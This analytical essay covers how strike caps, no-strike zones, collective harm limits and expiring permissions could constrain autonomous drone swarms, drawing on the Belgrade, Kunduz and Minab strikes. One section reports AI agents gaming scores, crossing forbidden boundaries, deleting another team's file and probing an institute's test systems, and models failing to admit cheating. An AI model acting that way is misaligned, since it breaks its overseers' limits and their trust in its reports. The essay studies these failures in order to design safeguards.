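At a Royal Aeronautical Society summit in London in 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a well-known story about a drone whose goal conflicted with a limit. The simulated drone's job was to destroy surface-to-air missiles, but its operator sometimes refused permission. Verdict's *Claim that drone chose to kill its operator denied* quotes him as saying that the drone killed the operator because it "got its points by killing that threat".

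This never happened, even in simulation. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* reports that Hamilton later said he "mis-spoke", that the story was a thought experiment from outside the military, and that the Air Force had never run the experiment. The story is therefore not evidence of how drones behave.

The imaginary drone illustrates a design mistake. It earns points for every missile site it destroys, with or without permission, so the operator's refusal is only an obstacle. If the drone could not release a weapon without approval, it would gain nothing by killing the only person able to approve a strike.

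### Language-model planners that break rules

Planners built on language models can turn an ordinary written order into a plan, but they may break a rule they were given. *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the AI security company Gray Swan in December 2026, measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. For each of 20 models, it reports the average share of runs with cheating across 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) writes in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that cheating includes tampering with the scoring, undermining the purpose of the task and crossing a forbidden boundary. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was using.

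The table combines rates from Gray Swan's site with others from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The best models rarely cheat, but a planner that broke a rule in 0.8 percent of missions would have a 55 percent chance of breaking one at least once in 100 missions. The rate for drone missions could be higher or lower, since the models were not tested on military tasks.

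The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that every model it tested sometimes tried to cheat on cybersecurity tasks. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 12.6 percent, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* also describes a task that a configuration error had made impossible. The model kept trying to cheat and eventually tried to gain access to the institute's own test systems, which set off a security alert but did no damage. This is one incident, but commanders should worry about this behavior most, because a system given an impossible order should report the problem rather than look for a way around the rules.

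Asking the model afterwards whether it broke the rules is unreliable. AISI found that models did not consistently admit their attempts to cheat. They described these attempts as wrong less than half the time, though some may have misunderstood the rules.

Clearer rules can help. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra to show its "ability" at chess against a strong program. The model used a chess engine in all 20 games and lost none. When Hoang defined "your own ability" as the model's own reasoning, the model never used the engine in five games and lost all five. Five games are too few to establish that the rate of engine use is low, since a true rate of 45 percent would be compatible with this result. Still, the first result may partly reflect a vague rule rather than a disregard for rules, and the term "armored vehicles" is vague in the same way.

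Agents that share their work can copy each other's violations. In experiments with 20,111 AI agents, Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, found that 94 percent of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, and 34 percent cheated even after seeing an AI reviewer reject it. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. If each drone had its own language-model planner, blocking one drone's forbidden plan might not be enough. The swarm should also avoid passing that plan to the other drones as an example.

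A shield like the one Kekatos and colleagues tested can still block a language model's forbidden actions. But it cannot enforce a limit that nobody has formalized, such as "avoid unnecessary harm to civilians", so the model's own tendency to follow rules matters for those limits.

Testers could measure how often a planner tries to break the rules by giving it simulated drone missions, some of which can't be completed within the limits. For each of those, they would record whether the planner reported the conflict, dropped part of the goal or broke a limit. They should run the tests without a shield first, because a shield would block forbidden actions and hide the planner's attempts.

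## Limits on the whole swarm that limits on each drone miss

Even if every drone obeys every rule written for it, the swarm can do more harm than the commander would accept. The order to the twelve drones has only one rule for the group, the cap of four strikes.

### How small harms add up

Suppose the commander drops the cap and permits any strike with an expected harm of up to 0.5 civilian deaths. If each of the twelve drones makes one strike at that limit, they all comply, but the expected total is 6 deaths, compared with 2 under the cap of four strikes. If each strike independently has an even chance of killing one civilian, the chance that no civilians die is 1 in 4,096.

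The total also grows with the size of the swarm. Kallenborn argues that a large enough swarm could pass any threshold for mass casualties, and gives the example of 10,000 drones with large bombs and missiles. If each drone made one strike, at 0.5 deaths per strike, the total would be 5,000 deaths.

A collective limit sums the harm over drones, area and time:

total harm = Σ (over all drones) Σ (over each drone's strikes in area D during the last T minutes) expected harm

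□[0,60] (total harm ≤ H)

Like the cap on strikes, this limit applies for 60 minutes, so that it also covers any strike made after the 40-minute mission should have ended. The commander has to choose D, T and H. With the whole box as the area, the whole mission as the period and a ceiling of 2, the swarm can make four strikes at 0.5 each. All four could hit the same district, so the commander could add a ceiling of 1 for any circle with a 500-meter radius. Fixed districts would work less well, because two strikes 50 meters apart on opposite sides of a border would count toward different totals. A short period would also weaken the limit, because a ceiling of 1 for any ten minutes would permit about eight strikes in the 40-minute mission.

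Adding up the estimates for each strike only approximates the expected number of deaths. If two strikes each have an independent 50 percent chance of killing the same person, the sum is 1, but the expected number of deaths is 0.75. This overestimate errs on the safe side. An underestimate is more worrying, and can happen when a second strike on a street kills people who came to help those wounded by the first.

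### Effects that a sum leaves out

Two drones may find the same tank at the same moment and both attack it. The second strike endangers civilians again but gains almost nothing, and it uses up one of the four strikes.

Strikes can also cut off an escape route. Suppose three roads lead away from the hospital, and the drones destroy a tank on each of them, more than 500 meters from the center. Each strike obeys the order, but together the wrecks block all three roads, and ambulances can't get through. Enforcing a rule such as "leave at least one road open" would require a road map and a shared record of strikes.

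The way drones work together can also make a swarm more likely to misidentify a target, even when no individual drone becomes less accurate. Suppose that whenever one drone detects a vehicle, the others come to look, and any drone that classifies it as armored is allowed to strike. If each drone mistakes 2 percent of buses for armored vehicles and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of twelve drones misclassifies a given bus is about 22 percent.

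The ICRC also warns of unforeseen interactions between autonomous weapons and other weapon systems, including the enemy's. Testers can find some of these interactions by simulating the whole swarm, but they will not find all of them. A cap on total strikes limits the damage even when nobody has predicted the cause.

### One attack or many?

Whether the law requires a commander to consider the total civilian harm expected from a swarm's strikes depends on what counts as one attack. Sari, in *Indiscriminate attacks and the proportionality rule*, describes proportionality as an absolute ceiling on the civilian harm expected from an attack. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law defines attacks as acts of violence against an adversary, in offense or defense. This definition does not settle whether a swarm's strikes are one attack or several.

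In *The Scope of an Autonomous Attack* (2024), Jonathan Kwik, a researcher at the Asser Institute, compares the possible readings of "attack". If every shot is a separate attack, the commander has to make a legal judgment about each one, which rules out autonomous weapons altogether. If everything that follows one activation is a single attack, the commander can authorize a great deal of autonomous activity with one judgment. Kwik rejects both and groups strikes by how close they are in time and space. The grouping also determines how often the commander has to verify the target or consider canceling the attack.

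The Asser Institute (2024) illustrates the difference with a commander who activates a weapon twice in one day. The weapon first fires seven shots at a platoon of four tanks. Three hours later, it fires six at four tanks guarding a city's main routes. That makes 13 attacks if each shot counts, eight if each target counts, and two if each activation counts. Kwik's method gives five, presumably because the platoon forms one group and the other four tanks are far apart. The institute says there is no consensus on the right reading.

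The choice matters more because harm and military advantage do not always add up across strikes. If they did, a set of proportionate strikes would always be proportionate in total. If the enemy retreats after losing eight vehicles, for example, four more strikes may gain little. Harm can also grow faster than the number of strikes, as when the third wreck blocks the last open road. Chatham House (2018) writes that those assessing proportionality must consider whether the attack will cause the expected harm. If a patient dies because all three roads are blocked, the death is hard to attribute to any one strike.

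A commander who assesses each strike separately can overlook the total harm, but a limit on the total alone can hide one bad strike among several good ones. Suppose a commander accepts one expected death per tank. Three strikes with 0.1 expected deaths each and a fourth with 3 add up to 3.3 for four tanks. That is within the total limit of 4, although the fourth strike exceeds the limit for a single tank.

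The Asser Institute associates narrow readings with humanitarian interests and broad ones with military efficiency. This association holds for how often a person must make a judgment, but is less clear for cumulative harm, which a narrow reading can miss. A legal research project described on Trea calls this a blind spot in the law and proposes an additional test of "strategic proportionality", which would weigh cumulative harm against a side's strategic objectives. Mental harm can also accumulate, and *Protections against cumulative mental harm under international humanitarian law* (Diamond and van Benthem, 2026) examines whether existing law protects civilians from it.

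Commanders can limit both the harm from each strike and the total harm from all strikes, even before lawyers agree on which of the two the legal limit applies to. Using both limits prevents small harms from adding up to too much, and also prevents a single strike from causing excessive harm while staying within the total.

### Logics that count drones

*Multirobot Coordination with Counting Temporal Logics* (Sahin, Nilsson and Ozay, 2018) extends temporal logic with a term that counts robots, because counting requires unwieldy formulas in ordinary temporal logic. The term [a, m] means that at least m robots satisfy condition a. Putting "not" in front turns this minimum into a cap, so □¬[bridge, 3] means that there are never more than two robots on the bridge.

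It is easy to write the wrong cap on strikes in this notation:

| Formula | What it forbids | What it still permits |
|---|---|---|
| □¬[release, 5] | Five drones releasing weapons at the same moment | Twelve drones releasing one second apart |
| ¬[◇release, 5] | Five different drones ever releasing a weapon | Four drones releasing three bombs each |

The second formula matches the order only if each drone carries one weapon. Otherwise, the specification needs a count of strikes rather than drones.

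Sahin and colleagues used their logic to plan routes for ten robots on a map with a fragile bridge. In their first plan, a one-step delay by one robot could have broken a rule. They then made a plan that tolerated timing differences of up to two steps, and real ground robots followed it without communicating. The extra tolerance raised the average planning time from about 17 minutes to 9.5 hours with their general method, but only from about 4 minutes to 5 with a version designed for grids. In a separate test, a simpler form of the logic planned for 500 robots in about 13 seconds.

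These robots could keep to their limits without radio because the planner had fixed their routes in advance. The twelve drones cannot schedule their strikes this way, since nobody knows before launch where the targets will be.

*STL-GO* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) adds counting to signal temporal logic. Its operators work on graphs, or maps of the links between drones, such as which ones can communicate or how far apart they are. A programmer could require that at least one other drone within 1,000 meters also classifies the target as armored. In the bus example, requiring two of the twelve drones to agree would cut the chance of a mistake from 22 percent to about 2.3 percent if their errors were independent. Because the drones run the same software, their errors would partly coincide, and the real benefit would be smaller.

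Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their logic generally cannot express sums of measured quantities, which a limit on total harm requires. *SaSTL* (2019), a logic designed for monitoring cities, comes closer by adding up values over an area. A longer version, *A Novel Spatial-Temporal Specification-Based Monitoring System for Smart Cities* (2021), divides the margin on a sum by the number of locations. If four strikes have a total expected harm of 1.4 and the ceiling is 2, the margin is 0.6, or 0.15 per strike. If each estimate were too low by more than 0.15, the true total would exceed the ceiling.

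*Swarm-STL* (2025) simplifies planning by representing a swarm as its center and a shape that encloses it. The center alone would be misleading for a no-fly zone. If twelve drones were evenly spaced on a ring 700 meters from the hospital, they would all obey the 500-meter rule, but the swarm's center would be directly over the hospital.

### What researchers have monitored in simulated swarms

Zhao and colleagues simulated drones flying between their stations and places to watch. They checked 81 two-minute periods to see whether one drone stayed at least 0.3 miles from all the others, and whether every drone did:

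| Drones in the swarm | Periods in which one drone kept its distance | Periods in which all drones did |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 76 | 76 |
| 10 | 74 | 64 |
| 50 | 59 | 0 |
| 500 | 65 | 0 |

In a swarm of 50 drones, one drone kept its distance in 73 percent of the periods, but there was no period in which all 50 did. Good results for individual drones are therefore weak evidence of how a large swarm will perform.

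Balakrishnan, Paul and colleagues (*Monitoring Spatially Distributed Cyber-Physical Systems with Alternating Finite Automata*, 2025) monitored simulated swarms of 3 to 15 drones. One rule required an isolated drone to reconnect within a second. Another required the drones to avoid obstacles and stay in contact with a ground station, directly or through other drones, until they reached their goal. Each check took less than 0.3 milliseconds on average, while new data arrived every 10 milliseconds. Neither study monitored strikes or civilian harm, and Balakrishnan and colleagues assumed a central clock.

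A drone that has lost contact with part of the swarm may not be able to tell whether the swarm is within its limit. Zhao and colleagues developed a monitor that uses only the information one member has and returns "true", "false" or "unknown". Suppose each of the twelve drones carries one weapon, and one drone has lost contact with three others. If it knows of one strike, the total is between one and four, so the cap of four holds and the monitor returns "true". If it knows of three, the total is between three and six, and the monitor returns "unknown".

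Zhao and colleagues also tested the monitor on a month of data from a bike-sharing system. With complete data, a rule against bikes piling up at neighboring stations held on 12 days and failed on 19. With only nearby data, the monitor confirmed that the rule held on those 12 days but returned "unknown" for all 19 days when it failed. A drone that treated "unknown" as permission to fire could likewise miss every violation, so it should hold fire when the monitor returns "unknown".

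### Six strikes under a limit of four

A shared count can fail when the enemy jams the links between drones, which Kallenborn considers a likely target. Suppose the swarm has made two of its four strikes and then splits into two groups that cannot communicate. Each group's count shows two strikes left, so the swarm could make six in total. In general:

possible strikes = strikes already made + number of groups × strikes left

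With three groups, the total could reach eight. A short message delay can cause the same error without a split. If the swarm has made three strikes and two drones release weapons within the same half second, the total reaches five.

The survey *Formal Synthesis of Controllers for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024) mentions a logic that accounts for the maximum number of groups a swarm may split into. A planner could use it to keep the drones together, but an enemy could still split the swarm by jamming it. The swarm therefore needs a way to stay within its overall limit after a split.

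With **fixed quotas**, the commander gives one strike to each of four drones before launch, and the other eight only search. This works without radio contact. But if the enemy shoots down three of the twelve at random before any has fired, the swarm loses one of its four strikes on average. A search-only drone may also find a tank that none of the four strike drones can reach in time.

**Tokens** are digital permissions that drones can pass to each other, each good for one strike. The swarm starts with four. Two remain after the split, so the two groups together can make only two more strikes. To prevent duplicates, the sender has to delete a token before the receiver can use it, so if the message transferring it is lost, the swarm loses that strike. The swarm also cannot replace the token of a silent drone, because that drone may still be able to fire. An enemy must not be able to forge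 or copy tokens.

The third option is to **halt** when the drones lose contact. They have to agree on each strike beforehand, because two separated groups could both fire before noticing the broken link. If all twelve must agree, the enemy can end the attack by shooting down one drone. A less strict rule would require seven of the twelve to agree. Two separate groups cannot both have seven members, and any two sets of seven share at least two drones, so every set that approves a strike includes drones that hold a record of each earlier one. But an even split would stop both groups, and after six losses the swarm could not strike at all.

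| Method | Most strikes after the split | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Shared count alone | Six | Breaks the limit |
| Fixed quotas | Four | Most drones can never strike |
| Tokens | Four | Lost tokens, and more complicated software |
| Halt without agreement from seven drones | Four | Jamming or losses can end the attack |

*Substrate-Timing-Independence for Meta-State Stability of Distributed Robotic Swarms* (2025) proposes a fairly simple way for robots to agree, using a priority queue synchronized across the swarm. The paper's argument is that the number of robots is known and usually fixed, that none sends false information, and that a robot that drops out can synchronize again later, though the experiments did not include robots that drop out. In war, the enemy may shoot down some drones, which changes their number, and capture others, which could then send false information. Synchronizing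 later would correct the count of strikes but would not undo any extra ones.

Tokens are probably the best choice for the twelve drones. If the links fail, the tokens each drone holds work like a fixed quota, so the swarm loses little, and when the links work it gains flexibility. The same method can limit total harm. A budget of 2 expected deaths could be divided into 20 tokens worth 0.1 each, and a strike with 0.5 expected deaths would use five. Each drone could then obey the collective limit by checking only its own tokens, although the limit would be only as reliable as the harm estimates.

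### Does any swarm enforce a collective limit?

The published accounts of the major tests describe no swarm that enforced a cap on its combined strikes or total expected harm. The Golden Horde bombs divided targets among themselves, which can prevent two bombs from hitting the same target, but AFRL mentions no cap on the total, and the OFFSET team reports no test of one. A system with such a limit may exist, since armed forces keep many details of their weapons secret.

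A test would give twelve drones with inert weapons more than four permitted targets. The testers would cut the links at random moments, including between a strike and its report, and count the strikes by the whole swarm. They would also count the permitted strikes that the drones failed to make, so a commander could compare how many were missed under quotas, tokens and halts.

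## Limits that go out of date after launch

A swarm can count its strikes correctly and still attack a hospital that is missing from its map. The map may be wrong at takeoff because the hospital moved last year and nobody updated the record, or it may become wrong during the flight, for instance when doctors open an aid station in a farmhouse. Better record-keeping can fix the first problem, but the second requires a shorter mission or new information after launch, which is hard to get while the enemy is jamming the radio links.

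The best evidence on the first problem comes from strikes with crewed aircraft and missiles, because investigators have traced where the correct information stopped.

### The embassy that had moved

On May 7, 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, US bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, told a House committee that the intended target was the headquarters of a Yugoslav military supply agency, for which the CIA had only a street address (*DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing*, 1999). An intelligence officer estimated its position from three maps, using a field navigation technique too imprecise for bombing, and picked the wrong building. The real headquarters was about 300 meters from the embassy.

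Analysts then searched several databases for protected places near the target. Every database that listed the embassy gave its pre-1996 location, about four miles away, so the search found nothing. A no-strike zone around that location would have left the real embassy unprotected, even if every aircraft obeyed it.

US officials had visited the new embassy, and a 1997 intelligence report gave its address, but nobody entered that address in the targeting databases. According to Tenet, the databases existed to catalog targets, so analysts paid little attention to places that nobody planned to attack. His explanation probably applies to other no-strike lists too.

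One intelligence officer suspected that the building was not the supply agency. He called the task force in Naples three days before the attack and again on the day itself, with the aircraft already on its way. His warnings did not stop the attack. The officers in Naples recalled understanding that the building was still a legitimate target, even if it was not the headquarters.

### The hospital that was on the list

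Before a US gunship attacked its hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, on October 3, 2015, Doctors Without Borders (MSF) had given US officials the correct coordinates, and the military had entered them in its no-strike database. But the gunship's crew had no ready access to that database, according to US Central Command's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz*.

The Washington Times (2016), drawing on the official investigation, reports that planners had several ways to download the no-strike list but left it out of the plan loaded onto the aircraft's computers. The crew then took off 69 minutes early, which left no time to load more data. Garamone (2016), in *Centcom Commander*, reports that the aircraft's satellite radio also failed, so the crew could not receive the list in flight.

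The crew was looking for a Taliban-held building but targeted the hospital, about 400 meters away, which roughly matched the description. Just before firing, they sent its coordinates to their headquarters, where officers knew the hospital was on the no-strike list, but nobody realized the mistake in time, according to AP. The crew fired 211 shells in 29 minutes. Doctors Without Borders counts 42 deaths.

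The Kunduz hospital strike is a strong argument for encoding limits in software. Headquarters staff had the right information and missed it. If the aircraft had carried the no-strike list, a check on the weapon release could have compared the aim point with the hospital's coordinates and blocked the first shell without a radio link. CENTCOM (2016) reports that aircraft now carry a preloaded copy of the list so that they depend less on communications after launch. A preloaded copy would not have prevented the Belgrade embassy bombing, because it would have contained the embassy's old address.

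### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, at least one US missile hit a primary school in Minab, Iran. AP (2026) reconstructed the attack and reports that it killed more than 100 children. The Pentagon had not formally released its findings by July, and in October it planned to withhold them until after the November midterm elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026). So the public account comes mainly from what officials told reporters.

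Those officials blamed old records. The New York Times (2026) reports preliminary findings that the United States was responsible and that outdated targeting data may have caused the mistake. The school had been fenced off from a neighboring military base between 2013 and 2016, but the database still classified the site as military. The Chinese broadcaster CCTV (2026), summarizing US press reports, adds that commercial satellite images from 2018 showed brightly colored walls and a soccer field. An analyst noted the change in 2019, but in a system that did not connect to the main database, as The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* also reports.

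Accounts differ on how much warning the military had. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared old and new satellite photos. But according to a CNN report in Egypt Independent, senior commanders bypassed, for the sake of "expediency", database warnings that intelligence on targets in Iran was severely out of date. Both accounts could be true, because a warning that a record is old does not show what has changed.

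Some staff also expected Maven, the Palantir software they used to plan strikes, to flag stale data. Palantir told reporters that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in it. A commander loading a no-strike list into a swarm could likewise expect the mission software to flag stale entries.

Programmers could give every record a date and have the software refuse to load a mission if nobody has checked the area's records within, for example, 30 days. A named officer could sign for exceptions, but the rule would help only if exceptions were rare, and commanders in a hurry to start a war might sign every time. The checks also require staff, and Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reports a 90 percent cut to the teams that help compile no-strike lists.

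Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) concluded from the reported findings that the military had failed to take all feasible precautions. In Minab, as in Belgrade and Kunduz, someone on the US side had recorded the correct information before the attack, and a shorter flight would not have saved any of the three buildings.

### How quickly an empty area fills

Flight time matters when the records are correct at launch and civilians arrive later. Suppose that nobody is near a possible target at 14:00, and that groups of civilians enter the area at random, twice an hour on average. Then:

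chance that nobody has entered = e^(−rate × time)

After 40 minutes, the exponent is −2 × 2/3, or about −1.33, so the chance is about 26 percent. The table compares this with a quieter area and a busier one.

| Time since the area was empty | One group every 5 hours | Two groups an hour | Twelve groups an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 99.7% | 97% | 82% |
| 10 minutes | 97% | 72% | 14% |
| 20 minutes | 94% | 51% | 2% |
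| 40 minutes | 88% | 26% | 0.03% |
| 9 hours | 17% | Under 0.01% | Under 0.01% |

The last two rows roughly match the endurance that manufacturers list for two real loitering weapons, about 40 minutes for the American Switchblade 600 and about nine hours for the Israeli Harop. To keep a 95 percent chance that nobody has entered since the check, the swarm would have to strike within about 15 minutes in the quiet area, a minute and a half in the middle one, and 15 seconds in the busy one.

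A limit starts to go out of date from the time the area was last observed, which may be well before launch. If the latest image is from 13:30 and a drone strikes at 14:40, the image is 70 minutes old. If an average of two groups enter the area each hour, the chance that nobody has entered since the image was taken is only 10 percent.

The formula also ignores people leaving. If each group stays for about ten minutes, the chance that at least one is present at 14:40 is about 28 percent, even though the chance that at least one has entered since 14:00 is 74 percent. The chance that a group is present stays near 28 percent however long the drones wait, so after a while further delay stops adding to the risk. But if the groups are families looking for shelter, who stay once they arrive, the chance that somebody is there keeps rising. Even 28 percent is high for a swarm. If it makes four strikes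 late in the mission, at four such places, the chance that civilians are near at least one target is nearly three in four.

Real arrivals are less regular than the formula assumes. A school day, a market or an evacuation can bring hundreds of people within minutes, and a nearby strike can make many people move at once. The rates in the table are invented, but analysts could estimate real ones from surveillance video by finding moments when no civilians were within 200 meters of a likely target and measuring how long the area stayed empty. They would need separate estimates for roads, fields and villages, and for each hour of the day.

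### Can checks before launch satisfy the law?

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack once it "becomes apparent" that the target is unlawful or that civilians would suffer excessive harm. The ICRC considers this duty customary law, which also binds countries not party to the protocol, such as the United States.

Supporters of advance limits can argue that careful checks before launch are enough if "becomes apparent" is read narrowly. On that reading, if the swarm has no link, nothing becomes apparent to the commander after launch, so the duty never applies. They can also point out that artillery is lawful even though a gunner cannot call back a shell.

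The ICRC reads the duty of precaution more broadly, as requiring attackers to do everything feasible to keep their information current up to the launch and during the attack. In its view, a self-deactivation mechanism or a sensor on the weapon does not fulfill that duty by itself.

The dispute is partly about when an attack starts and ends. *Regional Perspectives on the Application of International Humanitarian Law* (2025), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), summarizes consultations with governments and experts. Many participants thought that an attack with an autonomous weapon includes its activation, launch and navigation as well as the strike. If so, the twelve drones are attacking for the whole 40 minutes, and the duty to cancel applies throughout. Participants also suggested building in fail-safe features so that attackers can fulfill that duty.

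*Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Sari, 2026) describes target selection as narrowing a pool of candidates in several stages. This suggests a middle position, in which a commander does some of the verification before launch by choosing the area and the type of target. But the swarm still picks the particular vehicle later, when the commander's information about its surroundings may be 40 minutes old.

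The comparison with artillery is persuasive only for short flights. If civilian groups enter the area at a rate of two an hour, the chance that one arrives during a shell's 30-second flight is under 2 percent, compared with 74 percent during the swarm's mission. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, including military ones, so the law does not require a link that nobody can maintain. But a commander who expects jamming knows before launch that the swarm will be out of reach, and can still choose a shorter mission or another weapon. Under the narrow reading, attackers would benefit from choosing weapons they cannot monitor.

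### What each remedy does when the link fails

Planners can limit how old the information gets or supply new information during the flight. Jamming affects these remedies very differently:

| Remedy | When the enemy jams the link |
|---|---|
| Expiry times on permission to strike | Still work, using the drone's own clock |
| A shorter mission | Still works |
| Zones updated by radio | Updates do not arrive, and the drones keep the old map |
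| Onboard detection of civilians | Still works, as well as the sensors and software allow |
| Recall | The order does not arrive |
| Renewed approval | Permission lapses and the attack stops |

An expiry time should apply to permissions and never to prohibitions such as the hospital circle. A safe version adds a condition to every weapon release:

□[0,60] (release → age ≤ 10)

"Age" is the number of minutes since a person last confirmed that no civilians were near the target. The drone stops striking when that confirmation gets too old, but it keeps obeying every no-strike zone until it lands.

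Shortening the whole mission to ten minutes is simpler. If an average of two groups enter the area each hour, this cuts the chance that somebody has entered by the end of the mission from 74 to 28 percent. It also leaves less time to search, so a drone flying at 25 meters per second covers 15 kilometers instead of 60 kilometers. Alternatively, the commander could send three drones at a time in four ten-minute waves, but this reduces the risk only if somebody rechecks the area before each wave.

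If an aid station opens in a farmhouse after launch, a radio update could add it to the drones' no-strike map. Jamming may block the update for some drones, so that in a swarm of twelve, seven avoid the farmhouse and five do not. Numbering each version of the map would let a drone that regains contact notice that its copy is old and get the latest one from a neighbor. The updates also need authentication, because otherwise the enemy could draw no-strike zones over its own tanks or delete real zones.

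Onboard detection is the only remedy that supplies new information without a link. A drone that looks for people just before releasing its weapon has a picture that is seconds old. But it may not recognize what it sees, and no camera can see people inside a building. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In bad conditions, Maven's rate fell below 30 percent. Current software is probably better, and these figures are for objects in general. If a drone recognized civilians at those rates, a 28 percent chance that they are present would become an 11 percent chance of striking near civilians it had missed, or about 20 percent in bad conditions.

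A recall works only if the right person learns of the problem and the order gets through. In Kunduz, Doctors Without Borders began calling US officials about 11 minutes after the firing started, and the order to stop came about 19 minutes after that. A swarm could make all four strikes in that time. The military later gave the organization a direct contact at its command center, which should shorten the delay. But nobody could have recalled the drones in the Bakhmut test, because they flew without a link.

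With renewed approval, the swarm may strike only while a person keeps confirming the mission, for example every ten minutes, and it stops if no confirmation arrives. This is safer for civilians, but it lets an enemy end the attack by jamming the link, which limits set before launch were mainly meant to avoid. If the swarm is instead allowed to continue without confirmation, it keeps attacking with information that nobody can correct.

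For the twelve drones, a reasonable compromise is to have permission to strike expire ten minutes after the latest check of the area. While the link works, a supervisor can renew the permission, add no-strike zones or recall the swarm. If the link fails, the drones can continue the mission until the permission expires, holding fire if they detect civilians, and then make their warheads safe and fly home. An enemy who jams the link from the start would still face up to ten minutes of attack.

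Ten minutes is right only for some places. In the quiet area, a commander could allow the full 40 minutes and accept a 12 percent chance that somebody has entered. In the busy area, the chance is already 18 percent after one minute, so a swarm without a link would need to detect civilians very reliably or stay away.
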